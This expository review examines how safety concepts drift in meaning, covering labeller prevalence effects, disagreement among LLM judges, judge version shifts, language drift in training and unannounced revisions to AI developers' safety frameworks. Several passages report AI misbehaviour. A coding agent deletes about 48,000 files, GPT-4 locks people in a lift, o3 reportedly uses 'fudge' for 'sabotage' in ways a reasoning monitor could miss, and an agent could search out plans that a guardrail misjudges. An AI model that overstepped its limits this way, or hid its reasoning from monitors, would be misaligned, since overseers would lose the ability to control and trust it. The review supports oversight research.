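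The alternative is to revise the concept, which requires a choice even for diamond. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Nobody in 1900 knew about neutrons, so the older concept didn't specify how many to allow. The revised concept includes diamond made of radioactive carbon-14, which has eight neutrons. A definition that allowed only six or seven neutrons would fit nearly every natural diamond just as well.

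The harm from anchoring depends on which concept the programmers choose. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval machine whose builders want to eradicate disease and believe that witches cause it. If the machine measures its success by the level of disease, it will eventually discover that killing witches makes no difference, but it never will if it is anchored to the number of witches. NASA's booster joint is a real case of the same choice. An agent anchored to the original "1R" classification would have kept treating the backup O-ring as a working backup after tests had shown that it was unreliable. Anchoring to the purpose of a rule is therefore safer than anchoring to a theory of how to achieve it, but broad terms such as "disease" or "harm" leave more to interpretation and so more room for drift.

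### Scattered and coordinated errors of meaning

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on *semantic anchoring*, its term for how a sentence's many connections to other sentences and to evidence keep its meaning stable.

The proposed system estimates the probability that a sentence is true. Its training data keep facts apart from claims, so a statement by the Flat Earth Society enters the data only as something the society said. The system must separately estimate whether the claim is true. The same words express both the claim and the fact, and the system's interpretation of them has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions from many sources. If it came to interpret "irreversible" as "has no restore command", that interpretation would fit some of the records and clash with others. Explaining the clashes would make the system's picture of the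 world more complicated, which training is supposed to penalise.

When the evidence doesn't settle what a term means, the system should stay uncertain between the possible readings. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm by too much. The guardrail is therefore more cautious if the answer would be hazardous under a reasonably probable reading.

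Some errors of meaning will survive all this, but the paper treats isolated ones as tolerable because the harms in question need many errors that all point the same way. In the paper's example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one in 100 possible predictors makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

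That figure is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem groups possible predictors by how well they do in training. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most by which training can multiply such a share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most $C \times R$. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The algebra is simple, so nearly everything depends on the assumptions:

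- Dangerous predictors are rare among those that do equally well in training, so $R$ is small.
- Training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, and it doesn't favour dangerous predictors much by accident, so $C$ is small.
- With enough data, the system explains what people say mainly by facts about the world, and it either learns the intended meaning of a sentence or remains uncertain about it.
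- With enough computing power, the system's answers approach the probabilities that follow from its data and a neutral starting point, and nobody has chosen either of these to steer the outcome.
- A guardrail that used those ideal probabilities would keep the total risk acceptable, even though many small risks can add up.
- Withholding an answer is the safe choice.

The paper presents the assumptions about meaning as claims to test in a real system. Nobody can compute $R$ or $C$ directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in a search would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The theorem also covers one training run at a time. A company that retrains its predictor on new data can apply the bound again, but the bound doesn't compare how the old and new predictors interpret the same word.

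Errors of meaning are also less likely than other errors to be independent. A system that misreads "vulnerable" will probably misread it in every conversation. If one predictor in 100 has that misreading, that one could make all 10,000 errors. According to the paper, such a systematic error would be dangerous, but it would probably conflict with paraphrases and logical implications that training enforces. This is plausible for a common word, but less so for a term that a company has defined for its own rules and that appears in only a few documents.

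The argument also covers only harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction, which excludes the harms from many irreversible actions. The coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in one clean-up job, so a guardrail could have allowed the deletion by wrongly judging that one job reversible. The tolerance for isolated errors therefore doesn't extend to many of the cases for which approval rules exist.

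A 2011 ranking of ontological crises by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Pärnpuu reproduces, seems to directly contradict the argument. Armstrong gave the highest danger rating to a crisis that adds a lot of noise to an agent's goal, because people would find the change hard to detect. The two views probably differ because Armstrong was considering an agent that maximises its goal. Such an agent searches for whatever scores highest, so it can find options that noise has scored too highly. The predictor doesn't search, but one of its intended uses is as a guardrail for agents that do, and an agent that tries enough variations of a plan may find one that the guardrail misjudges. The paper's argument covers neither adversarial queries nor the safety of agents built around the predictor.

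## Experiments on people who apply a fixed definition

Many safety classifiers learn what counts as a violation from examples people have labelled. If the labellers' standard shifts while they work, the classifier learns a mixture of standards, even though the written definition stays the same. Psychologists have found that a person's standard can shift within a single session when what they are looking for becomes more or less common.

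### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked them whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged in colour from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share began to fall after the first 200 dots, dropping in steps from 50% to 6% by dot 351, and then stayed there.

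The first group labelled dots at the end much as they had at the start. The second group began to label as blue some dots that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues named this "prevalence-induced concept change", where prevalence is the share of cases that belong to a category. They published response curves and regression coefficients but no single figure for how far the category widened. In the follow-up studies, the curves moved apart mainly in the middle of the range, so the dots that changed category were mostly ambiguous ones.

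Four of those follow-ups tested how robust the effect was:

| Change to the design | Students analysed | Result when prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advance warning that blue dots would become rarer | 39 | "Blue" still widened |
| Instruction to label consistently, for some with a chance of a $10 bonus | 91 | "Blue" still widened |
| Sudden drop from 50% to 6% | 37 | "Blue" widened about as much as after a gradual drop |
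| Rise from 6% to 50% | 22 | "Blue" narrowed |

The bonus may have helped a little. In the statistical model, the effect was about 30% smaller for students who had both the instruction and the chance of a bonus than for students who had neither, but about 27% larger for students who had only the instruction. These coefficients don't translate directly into how far the boundary moved. Five bonuses of $10 are also a weak incentive, so the study doesn't rule out that better-paid labellers could apply a standard consistently.

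The same thing happened with more complex concepts. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students grew more likely to call a neutral face a threat. In the study closest to safety labelling, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. For one group of students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end than at the start.

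None of the students had a written definition of "blue", "threat" or "unethical". Levari and colleagues point out that questions about what counts as each have no objectively correct answers, so the studies measure people's consistency, not their accuracy.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

Older studies found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In one simulation of airport baggage screening, the miss rate rose considerably when the share of bags containing a gun or knife fell from 50% to 2%.

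In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced much of the conflict to feedback. They repeated the dot task online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analyzed data from 51 people. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the 2018 study. When the program told them after every dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. In a pilot, the range of dots people called blue narrowed about twice as much with feedback as it widened without it (1.2 standard deviations against 0.6).

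They propose that people track different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, someone may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. With feedback, they learn that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, simply because most dots aren't blue, and they tighten it.

A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of bumpy to rounded shapes, gave a similar result, except that the category widened only for people who did the part without feedback first. People who had just had feedback kept the stricter standard they had learned. Levari is an author of both papers, so this isn't a fully independent replication. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a nomination on a site that organises replications, still needs collaborators to repeat the 2018 work with new data.

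Feedback can't be the whole explanation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells as cancerous or not. The students had no feedback during the main task, yet they missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. But they had practised with feedback, and the researchers had told them the exact share of cancerous cells in each block, whereas the students in the dot experiment were at most warned that blue dots would become rarer. Knowing how rare the targets are may therefore matter as much as feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also applies the feedback explanation only to people who don't already know the prevalence.

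Adding more labellers doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistake. At 10% prevalence, a majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did. If each labeller is more likely than not to miss a target, adding labellers makes the majority more likely to miss it.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform for labelling medical images. One image in three had a known answer, and labellers received feedback on those images. Of the remaining cells, 20% were cancerous. When the known images had the same 20% share, individual labellers who answered yes or no missed more than a third of the cancerous cells. When half the known images were cancerous, labellers missed fewer but raised more false alarms. A company can therefore shift the standard its labellers apply by changing which known-answer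 items it uses for quality control, even if the definition stays the same.

### Competing explanations

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review range–frequency theory, the main alternative to the explanation from feedback. The theory is that people judge an item by where it falls among the items they have seen recently. If most recent dots were purple, a purplish-blue dot is one of the bluest in memory, so it looks blue. As support, they cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the rarer category also came to include more extreme examples. This kept the ambiguous items at the same relative position, and people widened the category less or not at all.

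The theory predicts the same effect for any concept, but some of the evidence doesn't fit. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, so what people already believe about a category may matter. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people counted more symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small. According to Lyu and colleagues, fingerprint examiners in another study became stricter about rare targets when they had feedback and showed no shift without it.

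Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network favoured the common category and missed 39% of the rare cases. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence isn't enough to produce the effect seen in people. But the network learned from correct labels, so it is probably fairer to compare it with people who get feedback, who also miss rare targets.

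Over years rather than minutes, a word's meaning can widen for other reasons. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) lists three proposed reasons why words such as "trauma" and "bullying" have widened: falling prevalence, growing sensitivity to harm, and deliberate efforts to stretch a term. Any of these could cause the long-term widening of a word like "safety".

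### Graders who change their criteria

People change their criteria because of what the cases contain, as well as how often a category occurs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching developers use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The user approves criteria and grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen picks the checks that best match those grades.

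Nine practitioners, recruited through a Twitter post, each had up to 40 minutes with the tool. Their default task was to check how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two required the extracted names to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how common exceptions were, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether "no hashtags" allowed the model to turn "#Nike" into "Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

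Much of this isn't semantic drift, because the participants were writing their own criteria, and someone who knowingly adds a criterion has made a decision. The proper-noun case is closer to drift, because the standard moved towards what the model was already producing, much as NASA's reviewers came to accept O-ring damage that was "within experience base". It becomes drift if a grader makes that change without recording it. One participant did the reverse and twice failed an output they thought was fine, to be consistent with their earlier grades.

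Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. Their study can't test this because the participants were a small group of experienced developers who had a single short session, little time to revise anything, and no deployed system to monitor.

Some later tools are designed on the assumption that criteria will change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, which helps users derive scoring rules from examples instead of having them write the rules first. But people also reinterpret criteria that somebody else has set. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators graded chatbot answers over several rounds. In the first round, they mostly took the answers literally. By the second, they were more familiar with the criteria and paid more attention to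 references, but they were not necessarily more accurate. They tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than by whether the sources were genuine or relevant.

### Following one labeller over time

Most research on labelling compares different readers at one time. These readers often disagree, and so do language models. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in one safety dataset. Researchers have to follow the same reader over time to detect drift, as they do in several papers from 2026.

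*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label uses of antithesis in research papers and mark whether each was annoying. Eighty items secretly appeared twice. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of them and the other to 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Only two of the repeated items switched to or from "annoying", both towards it, which is too few to tell drift from chance. A check with 80 repeats can therefore miss a near doubling in the rate of a rare label.

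Experts can also apply labels inconsistently over time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. In every myth, the expert chose much the same boundaries but labelled the segments differently. The study tested only one person on an unusually interpretive task, but deciding whether a passage counts as "manipulation" or "incitement" also requires interpretation.

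Other changes look more like tiredness or habit than a change of concept. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 simple images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably within the session. One worker improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The paper's three example workers were chosen because they drifted, so they don't indicate how common drift is. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9 and gave the same label in longer and longer runs. But they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about, so speed alone is a poor warning sign.

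### What a safety team might see

Applying these findings to safety labelling takes some guesswork. The dot and face studies used students who saw each image for half a second, and even the ethics-board task took only one laboratory visit. Few participants in any of the prevalence experiments were experts, and none applied a detailed written policy for months. Such a policy, with worked examples and a supervisor who answers questions, might keep labellers' standards steady. The DiagnosUs experiment is the closest to commercial labelling, but whether a cell is cancerous doesn't depend on the labeller's instructions, whereas whether something is a violation depends on the policy.

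Suppose the effect does carry over. A team labels 10,000 of a model's outputs each month and gives its labellers no feedback. In January, the outputs include 1,000 serious violations and 1,000 borderline cases. The labellers mark all the serious ones and 200 of the borderline ones, so the measured violation rate is 12%. By June, the developers have cut serious violations to 100, but there are still 1,000 borderline cases. With so few serious violations, the labellers now mark 500 of the borderline cases, and the measured rate is 6%. By January's standard it would be 3%, so the team has cut violations by three-quarters but thinks it has only halved them. It may then spend its effort on outputs that its own policy used to allow. Having the June labellers redo some of January's outputs would reveal the change, which is the idea behind keeping reference cases.

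A team that does give feedback could make the opposite mistake. If June's labellers missed 40 of the 100 serious violations and marked only 50 borderline cases, the measured rate would be 1.1%, and the problem would look smaller than it was. A classifier trained on these labels could repeat the error. On DiagnosUs, when cancerous cells made up 20% of the known images, combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and neural networks trained on those labels missed 24%.

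Without feedback, a rise in violations is the more worrying case for safety. Levari and colleagues found that "blue" narrowed when blue dots became common. Suppose a new model in July brings serious violations back up to 1,000, and the labellers go back to marking only 200 borderline cases. The measured rate would rise from 6% to 12%, but by June's standard it would be 15%, so the team would underestimate how much worse the new model is.

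## Experiments on models that read or learn a definition

A company worried about its labellers' shifting standards could have a language model apply the policy instead. If the model judges each output in a separate session, with no memory of earlier cases, a fall in serious violations can't make it stricter about borderline ones. But the company will replace the model when a better one comes out, and the new model may apply the same policy differently. Further training can also change how a model uses a word.

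### Five models, 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much models disagree about what a rule requires. The paper concerns constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses against written principles and developers train on its judgments. In its opening example, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. After hearing of a deadly outbreak outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out under the same law because holding them might do more harm.

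For the experiment, they adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The panel of readers was two Qwen models, two Gemma models and one Llama model. The cases were 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Each model decided whether the chatbot's response complied with a rule, and the researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts:

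$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of the panel that gave verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts, $D$ is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The panel judged all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations. One required the response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

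Much of this disagreement may come from conversations that have little to do with the rule. For example, one reader could fail a recipe because it doesn't mention equality, while another could pass it because it doesn't violate anyone's equality. As He and colleagues point out, constitutional AI has no step for deciding whether a rule applies.

The models seem to differ in how they interpret rules as well as in how often they make mistakes. The researchers told each model to read the rules narrowly, by their text, and then broadly, by their purpose. Where the two readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the verdict the model gave without either instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but by different amounts, and for a few rules most of them leaned towards the narrow one.

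### What a replacement could do

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a document that a developer actually uses. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

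The researchers read examples of the disagreements and attributed most of them to differences in interpretation. In one, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 judged this compliant because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude judged that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. No judge was consistently stricter, since o3 faulted an explanation of loan decisions for lacking a disclaimer and Claude accepted it.

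Suppose a company switches its grader from Claude to o3 while the Model Spec stays the same. The share of flagged responses falls by 12.6 percentage points, but the two models agreed on only 67.5% of verdicts, so nearly a third of the verdicts change. If all of those changes are between flagged and not flagged, about 225 of every 1,000 responses lose their flag and about 100 gain one.

Disagreement between models on a single day therefore gives an idea of how far verdicts could move when a company replaces its grader. It doesn't measure drift over time, because none of the models changed during the study. A successor might be much closer to the old grader than o3 is to Claude, or it might be unlike any model on the panel. The scenarios were also unusually hard, because the researchers designed them to force a choice between two values.

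### Safety judges under one policy

The best comparison of models judging AI agents' actions is in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Four small, cheap models of the kind companies use as automatic judges read records of agents' actions, along with one written policy, and called each record safe or unsafe. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 63% (GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) to 88% (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5).

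Some studies report closer agreement between judges. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the same harmlessness rubric and agreed on 92% to 95% of responses. But nearly all the responses were harmless, which makes agreement easy. Under one type of attack, GPT-4o-mini rated 100% of responses harmless, after rounding, and Sonnet rated 96% harmless, so the two disagreed about nearly every response that Sonnet flagged. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested models against three developers' specifications, found that most judges' average scores were within 0.05 of the mean across judges, though some pairs differed by more than 0.09. Averages can hide many changes in individual verdicts, as they would for the switch from Claude to o3.

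*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) provides more direct evidence of differing interpretations. It recorded which parts of the social network Bluesky's moderation policy each model cited. The correlation between Gemma 4's and Gemini 3.5's citations was 0.87 when the two models reached the same decision and 0.48 when they disagreed. The reason a model cites may not be what caused its decision, but random errors alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

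Random variation accounts for part of the disagreement in such studies. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge on an unchanged set of prompts, and 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed. That judge was comparing answers from two closely matched models, which is harder than spotting a clear violation. When Weng and colleagues reran their safety judges, between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. These changes aren't drift, because the judge's reading is the same on average. A company should therefore measure how often a grader's verdicts change on a rerun before it attributes every changed verdict to a switch to a new grader.

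### The same definition in different words

A grader usually receives a definition inside a longer prompt, and the rest of the prompt can affect its grades. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts that all defined a harmful response as one that gives specific, actionable information for the harmful behaviour. The prompts differed in phrasing, in whether they described the grader as an expert, and in whether the grader had to assess each claim separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each prompt to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

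DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Simple rephrasing accounted for most of this range, and three prompts with the same structure and framing could give rates 20.1 percentage points apart. Across all the models, the rate changed by 39.6 points for copyright requests, 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and not at all for harassment. The experiment had no human verdicts for comparison, so it can't show which prompt was right.

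Zhang treats the phrasings as equivalent, but "seasoned specialist" may suggest a stricter judge than "expert". Weng and colleagues controlled for this by having three people check that each rewrite of their policy kept the same duties, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. Even so, collecting the policy's exceptions in a section at the front changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's, on top of the changes that reruns produce. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model they tested, showed no such effect from any of the equivalent rewrites.

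They also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. They conclude that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength", but their figures don't support this, because the real change had an effect several times larger. The judges do follow a policy's content, but some of their verdicts also depend on its layout. This probably isn't a change in the definition of "unsafe" they use, particularly when the verdict flips on a clear case unrelated to the moved exception.

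When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes to the policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of this is probably rerun noise, since GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest figure, changes 6.8% of its verdicts on reruns anyway. Still, it seems sensible to keep version labels out of the text that a grader reads.

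### Replacing a judge with its successor

Most of these comparisons involve models from different companies, while a company will often just move to the next version of the model it already uses. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied this by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals under the same rubric. They then imagined a reviewer who selects the top 30% of proposals:

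| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Selected proposals that changed | Part beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Replacing the old version of Gemma with the new one had the largest effect on which proposals were selected, even though Gemma's average hardly moved. The new version was stricter about weak proposals and more lenient about strong ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average. A company that checked only the average would have concluded that its standard hadn't changed. The shift looks like a change in the model's standard for a sound proposal. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same extra facts about each proposal barely narrowed the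 gap between old and new, so a difference in background knowledge probably doesn't explain it.

Mistral's case was different. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific comment on each one. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. Apparently it could still recognise flawed proposals but its scores no longer reflected this, which is a change in behaviour rather than meaning. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. A grader that failed this way on a safety rubric would be useless, but retraining it on the definition would be the wrong fix.

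Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of judgments with known answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Judges with equal accuracy can still give different verdicts. For example, two judges that are each right on 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions will disagree on 30% of them if they never get the same question wrong.

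Both studies mostly concern the quality of answers or proposals. They show that a new version can apply an old rubric differently, but they don't measure how often this happens with a definition of "unsafe" or "irreversible".

### Getting readers to agree

Courts face the same problem when judges read a statute differently, and He and colleagues borrowed two legal remedies. The first is to prescribe a method of interpretation. For the five rules that most divided their panel, they told all five models to use the same method, such as reading the rule by its purpose, and tried 12 methods in turn. On each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they were given no method. But the best method depended on the rule. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

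A prescribed method of interpretation also affects which verdict the readers agree on, since a narrow and a broad reading can give opposite answers. The method is effectively part of the definition. If a company changes it without recording the change, the rule's meaning can drift even if its text and grader stay the same.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. Here the researchers used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, and prompted it with each of the 12 methods to simulate 12 readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. One variant also penalised large edits. They tested the results on the 5,000 conversations:

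| Original duty | Revised duty | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
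| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produced large reductions. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these rules most of them saw no substantial shift in meaning. Their verdict on the torture rule is hard to accept. A response that describes torture neutrally complies with the new rule because it doesn't promote torture, but it arguably breaks the old rule because it doesn't oppose torture. (One passage of the paper swaps the two wordings, but the duties differ either way.) Readers may agree more about the new rule simply because nearly every ordinary conversation satisfies it.

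This changes the rule's meaning, and the experiment measured only agreement. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not be the one its writers intended. A company that used such a tool and described the result as "clarified wording" would be changing the rule's meaning without saying so. Also, 12 readings by one model may not predict how a different model will read the new text.

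### Training that changes what words mean

Training can also change how a model itself uses words. Researchers call it *language drift* when a system that starts out with ordinary language departs from it because training rewards something else.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, produced language drift with two small translation systems, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. They then trained the systems together, rewarding the first only for how well its English led the second to the correct German. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

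In the paper's illustration, a message meant to say "2 elephants and 1 lion" might become "floopy globber". If the first system also gets a reward for sounding like English, the message might instead become "democracy is a political system". The fluent version is more worrying for safety rules because a reader would have no reason to suspect that the words had new meanings.

The reward for plausible English substantially raised the English score, to 21.63. Adding a reward for matching a picture of the scene raised the English score to 23.65 and the German score to 27.87, so the systems didn't need a private code to do the task well. Even when the researchers trained only the second system and left the first system's English unchanged, the German score rose to 22.37, a rise about three-quarters as large as the one from joint training.

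BLEU can't distinguish words with new meanings from broken grammar or poor word choice. But the second system produced better German from the distorted English than it did when it trained on ordinary English, so the messages must still have carried the information, under a convention the two systems had learned together. That is a change of meaning, although in systems far smaller than today's language models.

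*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* cites a more recent example from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who reported that OpenAI's o3 consistently used terms such as "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in the reasoning it writes before it answers. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of sabotage could miss these terms. Their consistent use suggests that the terms have acquired a new meaning for the model and aren't slips.

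This doesn't show that o3 thinks about sabotage any differently, because the label may have changed while the concept stayed the same. A rule that depends on someone reading the model's reasoning fails if the label changes, while a rule that relies on the model to decide what counts as sabotage fails only if the concept changes. Observing a finished model also can't show when the usage began or which part of training caused it.

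### Detectors trained on an earlier version

One way to avoid relying on unreliable words is to use a *concept detector*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and estimates whether a concept such as deception is present. Its developers train it on examples from one version of the model. Fine-tuning the model changes those numbers, so an unchanged detector may stop working.

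Very small artificial shifts in the embeddings broke the safety classifiers described earlier. Real fine-tuning might mostly change embeddings in ways that a classifier ignores, so the result is a reason to test classifiers after an update, but it can't be used to estimate how many will break.

A detector's failure also doesn't prove that the concept has changed. Suppose a detector built for January's model catches 95 of 100 deceptive passages on that model but only 60 on June's. The company could train a new detector on June's model with separate labelled examples. If the new detector also catches 95, June's model still distinguishes deceptive passages from honest ones but encodes the difference in another way. If it catches only 60, the model may have lost part of the distinction, or may encode it in a form that a small classifier can't detect.

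Even a detector that works shows only that the model contains the information. June's model might represent deception well and still apply the word "deceptive" to fewer passages than January's model did. To find out, the company would have to compare how both versions classify the same 100 passages, which it can do only if it has kept January's model or a record of its classifications.

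## The record of changes in developers' safety documents

People and models can come to apply a term differently while its written definition stays the same. Developers also revise the text, some of them often. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Readers without time to compare versions must rely on the developer's account of the changes, usually a changelog or a blog post. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute wrote *Silent Revision* to measure how much those accounts leave out.

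### Tracing commitments from version to version

Zhu collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The collection has 43 framework files and 9 companion documents. Only seven of the developers have published more than one labelled version, which gives 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of those pairs in full, and Anthropic had published redlines for five of the other seven pairs.

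The study counts *commitments*, which are statements that bind a developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu followed each commitment from the earlier version to the later one and noted any new ones, 710 in all. A change is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what a result leads to. Rewording with the same force doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not, because those items only illustrate the rule.

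The next step was to compare each material change with the developer's account of the revision:

| Category | What a reader of the account learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed and in which direction | Meta listed a change for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | What changed, at least in general terms, but not how | Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
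| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments, and kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation |

If $M$ is the number of material changes in a revision, $P$ the number partially announced and $S$ the number that are silent, the *silent revision rate* has two forms:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}$$

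Microsoft made 21 material changes in its 2026 revision, of which it announced 3 and partially announced 5. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is therefore 18/21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 13/21, or 62%.

### What developers left out

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs with an account to check. They contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

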